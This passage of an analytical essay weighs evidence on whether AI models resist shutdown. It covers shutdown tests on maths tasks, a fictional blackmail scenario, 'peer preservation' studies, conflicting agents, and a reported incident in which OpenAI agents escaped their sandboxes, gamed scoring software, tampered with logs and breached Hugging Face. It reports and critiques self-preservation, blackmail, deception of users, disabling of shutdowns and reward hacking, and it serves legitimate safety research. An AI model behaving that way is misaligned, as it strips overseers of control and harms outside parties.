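A model might prevent a shutdown because it needs to be running to finish its task, or because it has acquired the goal of surviving whatever the task. Members of both teams agree that something like a drive to finish the task, rather than a general wish to survive, explains much of the behaviour in this experiment. The last two rows of the table support this view, because a model that valued its own survival would have had the most reason to resist when it faced deletion, and some reason to resist even with its task complete.

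This is close to what the argument for instrumental convergence predicts, though some people take it as a refutation. The system in the earlier worked example disabled its switch only to protect its task. Once the task is over, the value that a shutdown would destroy (*V*) is zero, so the system has no reason to disable the switch. A firm instruction to comply works like a large penalty for defiance (*d*).

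Readers debated this point with one of the two researchers in the comments on their post. He distinguished between resisting shutdown to complete an assigned task and having a trained tendency to seek survival across tasks. He thought the first was enough to explain the results, and said he no longer counted the experiment as evidence for the second. One reader replied that the distinction hardly matters. The reader argued that if a system works out in each session that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, it will resist across many different tasks without any lasting wish to survive. The reader thought the models did recognise the advantage of staying on, but gave more weight to explicit instructions.

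They disagree mainly about whether people will be able to set a system's priorities by writing them down. The researcher would worry much less if a written instruction to put shutdown above everything else reliably worked. The reader expects each such instruction to block only one kind of unwanted behaviour.

So far, the experiments support the researcher's view for most of the models tested. But they used easy maths problems, so the models lost very little by being shut down. The worked example suggests that an instruction strong enough to outweigh a small *V* may be too weak for a large one, such as the loss of a months-long project. A similar experiment with a long and valuable task would test the third premise much better.

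### A threat of replacement

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic devised a fictional scenario with higher stakes. According to LawAI, a research institute for AI and law, 16 leading models acted as email agents for an invented company. Each had a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, and could read the company's messages and send its own. In the best-known version, the messages revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

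LawAI writes that essentially every model was willing to attempt crimes, even murder, to avoid replacement or shutdown. Lynch and colleagues are more restrained in their own summary, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. They write that models from every major provider they tested showed "at least some willingness" to do harm when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals, and that the researchers knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

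One variation helps distinguish acting to finish a task from acting to preserve oneself. Lynch and colleagues removed the assigned goal and told the models that their replacement had exactly the same aims. Most models still resorted to blackmail. In their reasoning, some wrote that they had served the company well, so their shutdown must be bad for it. Some wrote that the new model might not really have the same aims, and others wrote simply that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the blackmail came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup, but could not say how much each contributed.

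This seems to conflict with the finding that models accepted being wiped and replaced. The instructions may explain the difference. Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models explicitly to let the shutdown happen, whereas the threat of replacement in Lynch and colleagues' scenario came from emails the model happened to read. Models may have a weak tendency to avoid replacement that affects their behavior only when their instructions don't cover the case. Rajamanoharan and Nanda allow for a mild preference of this kind.

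The models may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story. The scenario supplied a danger, a deadline and a secret, and left few ways to respond other than making a threat. A model trained on thousands of thrillers could make that threat without having any preference about its own future. If the behavior depends on a dramatic plot, it would be a poor guide to how the model behaves in an ordinary office.

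### Protecting other models

At the end of March 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that AI models sometimes protect other AI systems from being shut down, which they call "peer preservation". Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) says that nobody had documented this before. The researchers gave each of seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI system. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the models had no instruction or incentive to protect the other system, but all seven sometimes did so, at rates of up to 99 per cent. Some deceived their users, and some disabled the shutdown.

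*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a later paper on the same effect, claims in its full title that the models do this "in defiance of user instructions". Its supplement describes tests with added instructions to comply, tests inside two widely available agent programs, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, and scenarios in which protecting the other model would harm a trusted human partner.

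If the effect is robust, it partly supports the third premise. A model that blocks the shutdown of a second model is preventing people from correcting that second model, which matters in practice because companies increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But instrumental convergence doesn't obviously predict this behavior, because the second model's survival would not help the first one finish its work.

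Imitation is a plausible alternative explanation. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports a suggestion that the models' apparent loyalty may be "statistical mimicry of human social behavior". People often protect colleagues and have written a great deal about it. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, thinks it is more robust to say that the models are "just doing weird things" that people should try to understand better. He may be right to avoid a larger conclusion for now, but a supervisor who relied on one model to report on another would have a problem either way.

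Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that had nearly the opposite result. Several agents on one computer system had incompatible instructions, each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Nobody had told them about each other. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that their rivals were interfering deliberately, and they began stopping each other's processes. The assigned tasks are enough to explain the conflict. The agents treated whatever stood in their way as an opponent, but the obstacles were other software, and the experiment doesn't show what they would have done about a person.

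### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues think that much of this research repeats the mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Herbert Terrace began a similar project with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. But when he reviewed recordings of Nim's lessons, he found that the trainers had been prompting his signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs, most of them requests for an orange repeated in no particular order. Nim had learned that making a lot of signs would get him what he wanted.

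The comparison leads to several complaints about research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want. One complaint is that striking stories spread more widely than the facts behind them. In a famous case, GPT-4 tried to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and claimed to be blind. Accounts of the case often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website because the model could not.

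Summerfield and colleagues also find that many experiments lack a proper comparison. In a study of models that deliberately underperform, the models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to, which is as much evidence of obedience as of deceit. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although such moves may just be bad. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that study's main result for o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games.

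Some critics of shutdown tests argue that a sinister cover story can make an ordinary result look alarming. Suppose a user tells a model to recommend one dessert and also tells it that another is better. Nobody will worry if the model sometimes recommends one and sometimes the other. The critics say the same applies to a model instructed both to solve all the problems and to shut down. If it sometimes follows one instruction and sometimes the other, they argue, that is not evidence of a danger to humanity.

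This was a good criticism of the experiments when they made it in July 2025, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results that year support it. But it explains the highest rates of shutdown resistance less well. A model that wavered between two instructions would follow each some of the time, but o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 put the task ahead of the shutdown in about nine trials out of ten. That looks more like a settled priority, even if a clearer instruction can reverse it. Whether the cover story involves a shutdown or a dessert also matters in practice, because only resisting shutdown can keep people from switching the model off.

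Summerfield and colleagues also object to psychological language. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt people offstage, so the audience can infer little from one performance about what the actor will do elsewhere. They warn against reading a model's written reasoning as a report of its thoughts, because models often leave out information that changed their answers. This weakens the evidence from Lynch and colleagues' scenario in particular, since the model's written remark that "self-preservation is critical" may have had little to do with why it sent the threat.

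They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously, and they do not conclude that AI systems cannot scheme or that future ones are unlikely to. To meet their standards, researchers would have to state in advance which results would count for and against resistance, vary the cover story, and report how often the behaviour occurs under ordinary instructions.

### The breach of Hugging Face

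A year after *Lessons from a Chimp*, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. No one had written a scenario to tempt them. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

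Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Between 7 and 13 July, the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs as part of this effort. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports more than 70,000 messages and files, and says about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

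*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that in METR's reconstruction, the agents attacked to find out how the scoring software worked. They were therefore pursuing the task they had, or a distorted version of it in which a good score mattered more than the skill it was supposed to measure, and the attack can be explained without assuming a new goal. Defenders of the third premise had long described this gap between what trainers reward and what they want. In this case, it led the agents to attack a company that had no part in the test.

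Several facts limit what one can infer. OpenAI says that these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the same models might have behaved differently as products. The agents were taking a hacking test, which may have made hacking seem like an appropriate response to almost any difficulty. The 700 agents were not 700 independent observations, because they were reading each other's messages and a plan one proposed could spread to the rest. At least one agent described another's activity as malicious and refused to take part.

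The evidence about motive is also imperfect. According to noze, about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. One reader of the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" on the investigators while taking credit for an independent inquiry. Outsiders also do not know why the models behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

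Even with these limits, the incident counters two standard doubts about laboratory results, because the agents kept up a joint project for days and attacked a real target. It is much weaker evidence on whether agents resist correction. Tampering with logs can make a fault harder to correct by hiding what happened, but the agents seem to have done it to deceive the scoring software, which is different from trying to stop OpenAI's staff from shutting them down.

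Homeland Security News Wire recommends a test for this. In a "stand-down drill", an organisation orders its agents to stop while they are working together, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and have stopped all activity. The article focuses on protecting the organisation, but published results from many such drills would also show how often agents stop when ordered to during real work.

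### From maths problems to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown. But he gives four reasons to doubt that the experiments show future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. All four concern Schlatter and colleagues' study, which he treats as the most comprehensive available.

His best reason is that the models in the study were not about to cause any significant harm. They had a task to do, and nothing suggested that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. A model that ignores a request to abandon some arithmetic might still stop when told that people will die if it continues. Defenders can answer that a system engaged in something large enough to be catastrophic may also have much more to lose from a shutdown. Nobody can test the real case, and a capable model may recognise a simulated catastrophe as a simulation.

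Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. This objection applies more strongly to Schlatter and colleagues' paper than to the evidence as a whole, because Lynch and colleagues and the peer-preservation researchers also found models interfering with a shutdown in quite different situations. However, all of these studies used simulations, and they could share similar design weaknesses.

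Most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which other researchers already thought unusually unsafe. Thorstad suggests that the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence *against* widespread resistance. The rates recorded after the researchers told the models to comply support this suggestion. Without that instruction, however, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and Thorstad calls these three the most capable models in the study. If greater capability made resistance more common, the results for the other twelve models would be less reassuring than they look, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

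Finally, he points to Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the models they tested. He concludes that developers should make shutdown requests clear and give reasons for them. This is sensible advice whoever is right about catastrophe, but it helps only where someone has foreseen a conflict between the task and the shutdown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to stay isolated, but they broke that limit once they had a reason to.

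Thorstad is right that there is a large gap between the experiments and the conclusion about catastrophe. The gap means that this evidence does not support the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. For the same reason, a model's good behaviour in harmless tests would not show that it would stop in a catastrophic case.

### The evidence sorted

The table sorts the experiments and the incident by four things that people often confuse. "Prevention of correction" covers an AI system's attempts to stop people from shutting down or repairing it or any other AI system.

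| Evidence | Pursuit of a goal over many steps | Action beyond set limits | Prevention of correction | Resistance for a goal nobody assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking tasks, 2025 | Yes, though most models made less than full use of their abilities | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shutdown during maths problems | Yes, but the task was short | Yes, where the instructions said to allow shutdown | Yes, in a simulation | No; finishing the task explains it |
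| The same test with shutdown given clear priority | Not the point of the test | Rare or absent | Rare or absent | No |
| Blackmail with an assigned goal | Yes, for a few steps | Yes, in a fictional company | Yes, in a fictional company | Unclear |
| Blackmail without an assigned goal | Yes, for a few steps | Yes, in a fictional company | Yes, in a fictional company | Possibly; role-play may explain it |
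| Protection of other models | Yes, for a few steps | Yes, in simulations | Yes, on behalf of another system | Possibly; imitation may explain it |
| Agents with incompatible programming tasks | Yes, for hours | Unclear | Only against other agents | No |
| Breach of Hugging Face | Yes, for days | Yes, against a real company | Partly, through attempts to tamper with logs | No; the agents were after a better score |

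The first two columns are well supported, and the breach of Hugging Face is evidence for both from outside a staged scenario. The third has several entries, but nearly all come from simulations, and in the shutdown test the behaviour became rare or disappeared once the instructions were clear enough. The last column has only two possible cases, and each has another explanation that nobody has ruled out.

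The third premise depends on the third column, especially on cases in which a system keeps resisting after people have plainly told it to stop. Grok 4's behaviour in the maths test is the clearest example so far, though even Grok 4 nearly always complied with the most emphatic instruction. The premise doesn't depend on the last column, because a system can resist correction in order to complete a task that someone gave it.
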